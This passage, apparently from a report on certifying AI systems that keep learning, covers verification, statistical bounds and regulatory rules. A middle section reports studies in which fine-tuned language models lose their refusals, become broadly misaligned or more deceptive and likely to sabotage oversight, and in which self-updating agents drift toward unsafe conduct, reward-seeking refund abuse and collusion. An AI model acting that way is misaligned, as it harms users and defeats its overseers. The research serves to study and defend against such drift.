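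The algebra also shows how much learning can change θ without invalidating the proof. An update that keeps θ between 0.0728 and 0.0777 needs no new proof. If an update moves θ to 0.255, the original proof correctly fails.

Neural networks need more work because their output depends on the input in a complicated way. One common method passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes a range guaranteed to contain every output. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, give an example in which inputs run from −5 to 3 and the output must stay between −2 and 12. The method first computes an output range of 0 to 13, which is too wide to prove that the output stays within the limit. Splitting the inputs at −1 gives ranges of 2 to 10 for one part and 0 to 5 for the other, both within the limit. Large networks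 may need an enormous number of splits.

Changing the weights changes all these ranges. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, observe that complete verifiers, which always find either a proof or a counterexample, had to start from scratch after even a slight change. Their tool, IVAN, saves the pattern of splits used for the old network, drops the splits that helped little, and starts from the rest when verifying the new network. In their small illustration, this reduced a proof from nine range calculations to three. On real networks, it sped up verification by an average factor of 2.4 for image classifiers and 3.8 for a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

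IVAN carries over the pattern of splits but not the verdict, because the updated network may break the requirement and the verifier has to check. Wei and Liu's method can sometimes carry over the verdict as well. It calculates a margin, and if every layer's weights have changed by less than that margin, the old proof still holds, as it does for a θ between 0.0728 and 0.0777. With this and other shortcuts, they sped up verification by as much as 100 times. They intend the check to run before a system acts on its updated network. If the check fails, the system has to stop and someone has to repair the network.

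Even with a fast verifier, someone must decide what it should prove. On snow, the toy car must brake much earlier than the dry-road requirement allows, so a verifier enforcing that requirement would reject the update the car needed. The maker would have to write a requirement for snow beforehand, and if it could foresee snow well enough to do that, it could have trained the car for snow.

### When two versions rarely disagree

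If a new version behaves almost exactly like the old one, some of the old evidence should still apply. The new version can fail on an input only if the old version fails there too or if the two versions behave differently there. So

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the old version's error rate is at most 0.1 percent and the two versions disagree on at most 0.2 percent of inputs, the new version's error rate is at most 0.3 percent. Engineers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers by running both versions on recorded inputs. If the versions agree on all of 1,500 inputs, the disagreement rate is at most 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the bound on the old error rate also has 95 percent confidence, the 0.3 percent bound holds with at least 90 percent confidence, since either bound could be wrong. Renggli and colleagues built this kind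 of check into their testing system, where a developer can require that a new model change at most 10 percent of the old one's predictions.

If engineers compare each version only with the one before, the bound gets looser with every update, reaching 8.1 percent after 40 updates of 0.2 percent each. They can avoid this by keeping a copy of the version they originally tested and comparing every update with that. Actual losses can add up too. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls such a decline across updates "bio-creep", and found that it regularly occurred in simulations when the approval policy had no guaranteed error rate.

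The bound also requires that the inputs be independent of the system's actions. Suppose a car makes 500 decisions on each trip, and the first is which road to take at a fork. The old version always takes the highway, where it fails on 0.01 percent of decisions. The new version takes the river road, where both versions would fail on 3 percent. On recordings of the old version's trips, the two versions disagree only at the fork, which is one decision in 500, or 0.2 percent, so the formula gives a failure rate of at most 0.21 percent. The actual rate is about 3 percent, because the choice of road changed all the later inputs. The condition comes much closer to holding for a recognition system whose labels don't influence what its camera films next, such as the waste sorter that Teledyne's algorithm improved.

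Even when the inputs are independent, the bound is tight only if the system has barely changed. If a third of a car's stops in January are on snow, and the new version handles them properly where the old one did not, the two versions disagree on at least a third of the inputs. The bound on the failure rate is then over 33 percent, even though the update made the car safer. The disagreement bound works for small corrections, which may be a good reason to allow a fielded system only those, but it can't support the kind of learning L2M was meant to produce.

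### Guarantees for the learning procedure

If every version is different, perhaps the guarantee should cover the procedure that produces the versions. DARPA justified its Assured Autonomy program partly by arguing that widely used machine-learning techniques lack the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness. But theorists have proved several results about lifelong learning that still hold when the weights change.

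Many of these guarantees belong to PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models fixed before it sees any data, and ends with another distribution, the posterior. With high probability, the learner's true average loss is at most its average training loss plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between the two distributions and shrinks as the data accumulate.

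Pentina and Lampert (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, extended this to a learner that uses many tasks to improve its prior. Their theorem bounds the expected loss on a new task. It assumes that tasks arrive independently from one unchanging pool, that each task's data are i.i.d., and that a loss is never greater than 1. The cap on loss matters for safety because a car hitting a wall can count for no more than one wrong answer.

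With 100 tasks of 1,000 examples each and 95 percent confidence, the theorem adds about 0.39 to the average loss on the tasks already seen, even in the most favorable case, where the distance terms are zero. If the learner had an error rate of 1 percent on those tasks, the theorem would guarantee an error rate of at most 40 percent on the next one. The largest part of this penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, and reducing that part to 0.1 percentage points would take about 14.5 million tasks. Pentina and Lampert used the bound mainly to design learning algorithms, which performed about as well as existing methods. A bound can be useful for that even when it is too loose to certify anything.

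Their theorem concerns supervised learning, where the learner's output doesn't influence the next example. In *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that acts, repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. They proved lower bounds on the average reward it can expect on a new task over a set number of steps.

Zhang and colleagues went further with EPIC, which learns in environments where each action affects what comes next. Their theorem assumes that the learner's distribution over policies depends on the past only through the previous policy, and that it changes by a limited amount at each update. With the memory of 25 tasks they recommend, one part of the penalty is 10 × H / K^(3/8), where H is the number of steps in a task and K is the number of tasks so far. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1,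 a policy can earn at most about H. After 2,000 tasks, the longest sequence they tested, this part alone is 58 percent of that maximum. Reducing it to 1 percent would take 100 million tasks. EPIC did better than EWC and LPG-FTW on most of the simulated robots in the experiments, so it seems to work far better than the theorem guarantees.

Zhang and colleagues also analyzed EPIC's regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best policy would have earned. Regret bounds typically show that the average gap shrinks as the learner gains experience. Suppose someone proved that, after T stops, the toy car would have made at most √T more bad stops than the best possible rule. After 10,000 stops, that would be at most 100 extra bad stops, or 1 percent. But under this bound, all 100 could still come in the first week of April. Because regret is relative, the car could also match the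 best available rule and still be unsafe if no available rule were good enough.

These results could reasonably help a manufacturer decide which learning algorithm to develop, but a certifier has to judge a particular car, and these bounds, like L2M's retention scores, describe only averages. Pentina and Lampert's bound covers only the next task, so it could hold even if the car forgot how to stop on dry asphalt. The assumption of one unchanging pool of tasks is also hard to defend for a system meant to keep learning because the world changes.

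### A fixed system in a changing world

Defenders of learning systems can reply that a fixed system's test-time guarantee doesn't last either. The Phoenix car passed its 3,000 stops with the same θ that makes it run the stop line in Duluth. Fregonara and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues' new test sets, on which accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues had tried to reproduce the original collection process, but most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images. If the guarantee fails either way, a car that adapts may be the better choice.

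The reply is right about the premise that test inputs resemble use. It also partly weakens the contrast over feedback, because a fixed car can change its own inputs too. Other drivers may learn that it always stops early and start cutting in front of it. But a changing world doesn't undermine the other two premises, so more of the evidence remains valid than the objection implies.

Suppose the fixed car moves to a place where 10 percent of its stops are on snow and the rest are on dry asphalt like that in the test. Its test result still holds on dry asphalt, so even if it fails every stop on snow, its overall failure rate is at most 10.1 percent. An operator who knows the share of snowy stops can calculate how much of the guarantee is left, and can restore all of it by keeping the car off snow. If the car has instead been changing θ all winter, the test result no longer holds even on dry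 asphalt. Without a limit on how far the updates can go, nobody can put a number on its failure rate.

When only the inputs change, Wei and Liu's method can reuse the old proof for any part of the input range that has stayed the same or shrunk. When the weights change, the method must check whether the margin still covers the new weights, even for inputs that the old proof covered.

A fixed design also lets engineers combine evidence from different cars. If 10,000 identical cars each make ten stops a day, the fleet makes 100,000 stops daily, and a day without failures supports an upper bound of 0.003 percent on the failure rate under that day's conditions. For a self-updating car, only its own stops count as evidence. At ten a day, it would need 300 days to make 3,000 stops, and its learning would have to be paused throughout.

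None of this makes the fixed car safer on snow. Its maker could know exactly why it fails on every snowy stop, and the learning car could have stopped failing by February without anyone being able to prove it. Where conditions change faster than a maker can test and release a new version, the learning car may well have fewer accidents. An operator could still prefer it, as long as a failure does little harm or something outside the learning system can limit the damage.

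## Language models that lose safe behavior when they learn more

The toy car lost its dry-road braking because training on snow changed the one number that both skills used. In a network with billions of weights, nobody can list which skills share which weights, and experiments on large language models show that new training can also damage behavior that the new data don't cover.

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It can answer questions, write code and, when a developer connects it to other software, carry out tasks as an agent. Before release, developers train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which is called alignment or safety training. Refusals are easy to count, so researchers can compare how often the model refuses before and after it learns something else.

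### Refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning on harmless examples affects a model's refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's online service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a publicly released Meta model with seven billion weights. They trained each model for one pass through a public collection of everyday requests and helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

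| Model and training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of fully harmful responses rose from 18 to 105. Safety consistently fell further for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so an average over all 11 categories understates the damage in those four. The fine-tuned models still did ordinary tasks well, so a developer who tested only the new task might not have noticed the loss of safety.

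Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The new training may have overwritten the safety training, which would be catastrophic forgetting. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, since a dataset such as Alpaca mostly shows the model doing what a user asks. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the loss of safe behavior worse, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so.

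*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) collects similar findings for narrower data. Training on grade-school math problems weakened the safety of Llama-2-7b-Chat, and training on long step-by-step reasoning could raise the risk further. Examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most harm.

The effect seems to be smaller in newer models. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and found the loss of safe behavior from ordinary harmless data "comparatively modest". They also found that some supposedly harmless datasets contain examples that content-moderation software flags, so those examples may have caused part of the earlier damage. The 2023 rates are therefore poor predictions for current models. But the three models have only about 3 to 8 billion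 weights, and a much larger one could behave differently.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained code with security flaws and didn't point them out. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Matched control training did not have this effect.

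The experimenters deliberately put flaws in this training data, whereas Alpaca was meant to be harmless. A system that learns from whatever data it receives in use could collect flawed examples by accident.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment from code to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. On 44 test questions, copies trained on wrong answers in any field were broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers were not. One copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in o3-mini, even though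 the only training signal was a score that favored wrong answers.

When the OpenAI researchers mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was bad, but for code it took 75 percent. In a more realistic case, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0 percent on the misalignment questions, yet it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer who relied on those questions alone would have missed these changes.

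Later work reproduced the main effect in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

#### Why the damage spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. They compared the features before and after the bad training. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained copies suppressed them.

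A possible explanation is that a model trained on a vast body of text learns to imitate many kinds of character, including reckless and malicious ones. Further training on bad answers may strengthen such a character because doing so makes all those answers more likely at once, and the character's other behavior then becomes more likely too. The two-weight model behaved similarly when it moved to the nearest solution for task B and got worse at task A. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites a consistent finding by Soligo and colleagues, that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one field only.

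Three studies from 2026 support parts of the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues changed single features in four open-weight models. This raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in aligned models and returned misaligned ones nearly to normal. They traced the features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* located the persona in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning, which makes it a more plausible cause than a pattern found only afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the damage varies by question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts its answer afterwards. Developers might use such predictions to decide where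 to test most thoroughly.

#### Limits of the finding

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, but largely because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

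Rao and colleagues also gave the model a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect. Emergent misalignment mostly means giving harmful answers to harmless questions, while Qi and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, so a model could pass a test for one and fail a test for the other.

### Agents that update themselves

A person chose the training data in all these experiments, but in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn from their own activity. Such an agent can change its weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). The researchers compared the agents' safety before and after several kinds of change.

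One of their examples of changing a model's weights was Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems and trains on its attempts. Every model they tested scored lower on safety after training on data it had generated itself, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also tested two models every 10 steps over 200 training steps, and safety declined gradually. A separate agent that operates a computer lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

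The memory experiment did not change the model's weights. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software-repair tasks for three rounds and saved summaries of its strategies. Before it had any memories, it refused 99.4 percent of a separate set of requests for harmful code. With access to the saved strategies, it refused 54.4 percent, and the share of requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

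A single event can cause this kind of damage. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. A smaller decline could have started earlier without anyone seeing it, because even ten safe responses out of ten would be compatible with a true unsafe rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

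*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests for the same kind of drift in sales, service, medical and financial agents. These agents store their "successful" episodes and look up similar ones when they get a new request.

Agents can also act unsafely when they reuse tools they wrote for earlier tasks. Shao and colleagues gave agents built on eight language models 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be useful for a more sensitive second one. On average, 65.5 percent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In nearly half of those cases the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, so testing the tools alone would have missed these failures. One agent wrote a tool that removed personal details from customer records and reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

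An automatic search for a better workflow reduced another agent's refusal rate from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow produced three answers and chose one, which looked innocuous, but the choosing step favored detailed answers. The most detailed answer to a harmful request could also be the most harmful.

#### How rewards wear down a trained habit

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed how a record of rewards can undo a model's training without changing its weights. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write and run code when solving math problems. They deducted 0.7 points for using code and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

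On an easy problem that the model can solve either way, it earns 1.0 point without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, using the tool earns more points on average if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. A model given only easy problems therefore gets evidence in favor of skipping the tool, a habit that will lose it points later.

Han and colleagues gave the model the record of easy problems, followed by hard ones. With no record, the version trained by reinforcement learning used the tool on 57.3 percent of hard problems and got 59.2 percent right. After five rounds of easy problems, it used the tool on 17.2 percent and got 45.2 percent right. The original model, without the extra training, fell only from 54.8 to 50.3 percent correct, so the trained version went from more accurate than the original to less accurate. Skipping a tool isn't dangerous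 in itself, but the same tradeoff applies to any precaution that takes effort every time and rarely helps.

They also had eight agents play a game in which collusion succeeded only if enough agents took part, and every agent could see the others' actions and results. When four colluders were needed, training against collusion had reduced the collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent, but the rate rose again over three rounds because early successes encouraged imitation. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion. The result is a warning for efforts such as DARPA's ShELL program, in which agents share what they have learned.

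### Fixed weights do not fix behavior

A language model responds to all the text in front of it. For an agent with a memory, that can be written as

response = f(weights, instructions + memory + request)

Locking the weights fixes f, but the same request can still produce a different response next month because the memory will contain different text. The car that read a changing record of grip could also respond differently over time, but its record was a single number. An agent's memory can hold any text, and a record of past successes may affect the model much as training examples would.

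*Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (Cai, Hao and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's knowledge as memory, which includes past episodes and facts, plus skills, which include procedures and rules of thumb. The agent can add, update, delete or combine any of these. In this design, frequently used knowledge eventually becomes part of the agent's core reasoning, so the boundary between memory and model may shift after a certifier has defined it.

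*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies the moment to watch. An observation becomes evidence, evidence becomes an instruction, an instruction becomes a workflow policy, and a policy becomes authority to use a tool. In the refund case, one customer's rating had become a policy. The survey's criterion is that safety has to survive each update as well as the steps that store and transform it, which means a developer needs to test the whole agent again:

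| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Weights | Refusals, answers to harmless open-ended questions, and earlier skills, including those far from the new data |
| Memory | The same tests with the accumulated memory loaded, repeated after unusual events such as a rewarded exception |
| Tools | Each new tool, and each reuse on a different kind of data |
| Workflow | The complete sequence of steps, because each step can look harmless alone |

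A new model version will read memories that an older version wrote, and tests of the new version with an empty memory would not cover that combination. Agents that keep a separate memory for each customer also diverge from one another, as the self-updating cars did.

One advantage of memory over weights is that a developer can read and delete it. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents a memory of past successes and failures, and none of the models behaved unsafely without that memory. Clearing the memory restores the system that the developer tested, but it also deletes everything useful the agent had stored.

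### What the defenses achieve and cost

The simplest defense is to mix safety examples into the new training data, a form of replay. Qi and colleagues added pairs of harmful requests and refusals to Alpaca. After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 31.8 percent without the added pairs, 21.8 percent with 250, 19.7 percent with 500, and 22.1 percent with 1,000. Even the lowest rate was well above the 5.5 percent measured before training, and the lack of improvement from 500 to 1,000 pairs suggests that adding more wouldn't have closed the gap.

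Kaczér and colleagues compared four defenses against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on flawed code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, then asked it general questions. One defense penalizes the model for departing from the original model's predictions. It is similar to EWC, but EWC penalizes changes to weights. Another adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the bad data, and removes it afterwards. The other two mix in ordinary good answers equal to 5 percent of the training data. One picks them at random, and the other picks those that a misaligned model predicts much worse than an aligned one. The table averages the results over the four kinds of bad data.

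| Defense | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | |
| Penalty on changed predictions | 1.6% | 1.3% | Blocked learning of arithmetic with redefined symbols |
| "Evil" direction during training | 0.8% | 4.1% | Stopped reinforcement learning from improving math scores |
| Good answers picked at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 5% more training data |
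| Good answers picked by comparison | 1.0% | 13.4% | 5% more data, plus misaligned models to make the comparison |

The penalty can prevent a model from learning a new task, which matters for a system that is supposed to keep learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented arithmetic problems in which the familiar signs had different meanings. Models with ordinary fine-tuning got 30 to 38 percent of them right, but the model with the penalty got at most 1 percent. The penalty kept the model close to its original behavior, so it couldn't learn a task that required a large change. The same penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, which it hadn't been able to do before, so the harm depends on how sharply the new task contradicts what the model already knows.

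Adding the "evil" direction failed in reinforcement learning because it prevented improvement on math problems. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66 to 91 percent, but with the direction added, accuracy stayed at 66 percent or fell to 38, depending on the strength. Mixing in good answers did not prevent learning, and accuracy was 91 percent or above.

Kaczér and colleagues concluded that picking good answers by comparison works best overall, because it cut misalignment by about 94 percent and still let the model learn. But each figure in their main comparison comes from a single run, and the defense limits the spread of misalignment without removing its source. After training on flawed code, the model still gave misaligned answers to 52.8 percent of programming questions, compared with 51.6 percent without the defense. The researchers wanted the model to learn its narrow task, whatever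 it was, but anyone using the code would want the flaws gone too. They also left refusals out of the added examples because refusals made the model's other answers less coherent. Misalignment and the loss of refusals seem to be only weakly linked, so a developer can't assume that this mixture would also protect refusals.

Repair seemed to require little data in OpenAI's experiments. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the model that had learned insecure code to 0.1 percent on the standard questions, although some misaligned behaviors in a broader test had not fully returned to normal after further training. Rao and colleagues' trouble with answer length is a reason to repeat such results with matched data before relying on them. The "toxic persona" feature might also serve as an early warning, because its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training data was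 bad and the model still scored 0 percent on the misalignment questions.

Defenses for self-updating agents have restored less of the lost safe behavior. Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4. Safety training applied to a model after it had trained itself raised its safety score only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step of the optimized workflow raised the refusal rate from 5.6 to 13.1 percent.

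### How far this applies to the L2M agents

The L2M agents were very different from language models. HRL's driving system learned from rewards in a simulator, and its developers never trained it to refuse requests. It also hadn't learned to imitate characters from web text, so the persona explanation gives no reason to expect bad lessons about rain to make it malicious. The language-model findings on how much safe behavior is lost, and how well brief repairs restore it, don't transfer to such systems. The consequences of failure also differ. Most of the language-model tests count harmful text, often as judged by another language model, while a car that forgets how to brake can hit someone.

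Two effects do carry over. Training on one subject can damage what a model has learned about another because the two share weights, and a stored record can change what a model does even when its weights are fixed.

L2M's measure of performance maintenance covers only the tasks in a system's sequence, so it would miss damage to any other behavior. In the fine-tuning experiments, the worst damage occurred in behavior that the new training data did not cover. Evaluators of a driving agent could choose a fixed set of situations that the agent never practices in its sequence, such as a child running into the road, and test a frozen copy of the agent on them after every learning block. If the agent has a memory, the frozen copy would have to include it.

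## Locked models and changes approved in advance

Evaluators can find out whether a system has got worse by testing a frozen copy after every block of learning, but someone with authority still has to decide whether the changed system may stay in use. Regulators mostly either require the maker to lock the model and seek approval for each new version, or approve a limited set of changes in advance.

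### Aviation approves one version at a time

EASA wrote its machine-learning guidance for models that finish training before approval and stay frozen afterwards, so the guidance does not cover learning in operation. The current edition, from March 2024, extended the guidance from Level 1 applications, which enhance human capabilities, to Level 2 applications, in which people and AI work as a team.

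Much of the guidance concerns what EASA calls "learning assurance", the planned steps a maker takes to show that it has found and corrected the errors in a training process. To meet it, the toy car's maker would write requirements for the braking rule, show that the recorded stops cover the intended roads and speeds, document how training arrived at a θ of 0.073, and test the result on stops not used in training. Retraining uses new data, so the maker would have to repeat most of that work for a retrained model.

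The FAA took a similar position in its roadmap, whose first official version came out in August 2024, according to FAA (2024) briefing slides. A developer has to assure each new version and also consider, at the start, the range of conditions the system will meet over its life. Once the FAA accepts the system, monitoring in service becomes part of the aircraft's continuous operational safety program. If conditions later move beyond the original range, the same program deals with the problem, as it would for a conventional system, so the maker of a locked model still has to account for changing conditions.

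The FAA also wants "sufficient and proportional" ways to assure a revision, but it leaves the details open. For the toy car, for example, a short check might be enough for a revision that moves θ from 0.073 to 0.075, because the new value stays inside the range already proved safe on dry asphalt by algebra. A revision that moves θ to 0.255 needs a new requirement and new tests.

Locking has not kept machine learning out of aviation. The latest standards for aircraft collision-avoidance systems replaced a scenario-based design with weighted risk models that engineers developed through machine learning. The FAA plans to gain experience in lower-risk uses first and suggests starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. One of its examples is an application that could compare an aircraft part with a computer model of that part and call for maintenance when the two diverge.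 The FAA expects such comparisons to work particularly well if the system is allowed to learn over time. A mistake would often lead to an unnecessary inspection, but a system that learned to overlook wear would be more dangerous.

### What a locked fleet pays for waiting

Locking a model means that the test evidence still applies to the product and that every copy is the same, but the fleet keeps repeating a known mistake until it is updated. HRL's team considered a delay of several weeks unacceptable, but the delay has to be compared with the mistakes that a self-updating car makes while it learns.

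Suppose each car makes ten stops a day, one of them on snow, and the locked version fails every snowy stop. If the maker needs six weeks to retrain, test and ship a new version, each car fails 42 times. A self-updating car that needs 40 bad stops to learn about snow fails about as often. The following year the locked design does better, because every new car ships with the snow version, while a new self-updating car starts from the factory parameters θ and fails 40 times itself unless the maker copies another car's learning into it.

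The result depends on how many failures occur before the maker's update arrives (the delay multiplied by the failures per day) and how many the system needs in order to learn. If it could learn from five bad stops, it would do much better than the locked car in the first winter. If the new condition lasted three weeks and never returned, the maker's update would arrive after it had ended. SRI's adversary keeps changing tactics and so repeatedly creates such short-lived conditions, which makes the argument for learning on board much stronger for some military systems than for road vehicles.

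A maker can also reduce the harm during the wait by telling owners to keep the car off snow, which takes a day. Owners may accept losing the use of the car on snowy days, but a commander may not be able to keep a vehicle out of use.

### Weapons that change after testing

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US policy for weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It covers only armed systems, so an unarmed surveillance drone that learned in flight would fall outside it. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

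A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. If the officials had approved a design whose algorithm adapts within stated limits, that approval would arguably cover later adaptations within them. This reading is untested because the directive has no separate provision for a weapon that keeps learning.

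After a weapon completes its initial operational tests, any further change, however small, must be verified and tested to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers use automated tools such as simulation where feasible and look for new operating states. The director of operational testing can order additional tests of each new state, or of the whole system if the possible transitions between states have changed.

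It isn't clear how this applies to learned parameters. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". If that definition covers θ, every update puts the toy car in a new state, and the director could order tests after each one. If it covers only modes such as cruising, braking and stopped, θ could rise from 0.073 to 0.255 without creating a new state, although the rise would still count as a change to the system.

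The directive relies on fast reprogramming to deal with surprises. Testers have to confirm that people can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data, and before fielding, officials verify that the reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behavior. This addresses the main weakness of a locked model, which is the delay in updating it. But if retraining takes a day and the tests take three weeks, faster retraining saves very little time.

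#### Pressure for speed in 2026

These rules may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated June 5, 2026, ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and review it annually. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the purpose was to keep pace with rapidly evolving capabilities. CSIS also argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the department accepted this, updates to that software could trigger the directive's rules on modified weapons even when the drone or missile stayed the same.

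A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns that a rapid update could put service members and allies at risk. He asked about safeguards if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. His worry is reasonable for a system that changes often, because there is already little time to test each version. Faster testing isn't necessarily weaker, though, since automated simulation can do some of it overnight.

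Under another 2026 memorandum, on defenses against drones, the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This saves time with a locked interceptor, because a repeat review would add no evidence. If an interceptor learned after each engagement, someone would first have to decide whether it still had the same configuration.

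Any rule that calls for new tests after a change also depends on people noticing the change. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The office responsible for education on the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February. The survey can't show how common the gap is because it covered only ten projects, some of them at an early stage.

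### The FDA's change control plans

Medical regulators had a practical reason to look for an alternative to locking, because software that reads scans can improve as hospitals collect more cases, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expected a maker to seek a new review for a significant change. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers describe changes beforehand. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that a maker would submit a list of the types of change it planned and a protocol for keeping the device safe and effective after each one.

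That proposal became the predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its first final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA authorizes the device and the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without further authorization. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that each significant change would otherwise require a separate one.

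Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. If cars came under the same rules, the toy car's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the car's maker might write |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Add a second θ for snow, between 0.2 and 0.3, and leave the dry-road θ at 0.073 |
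| Method | Train on at least 500 recorded stops on snow; test on 3,000 new stops per surface; keep the old version if any stop fails |
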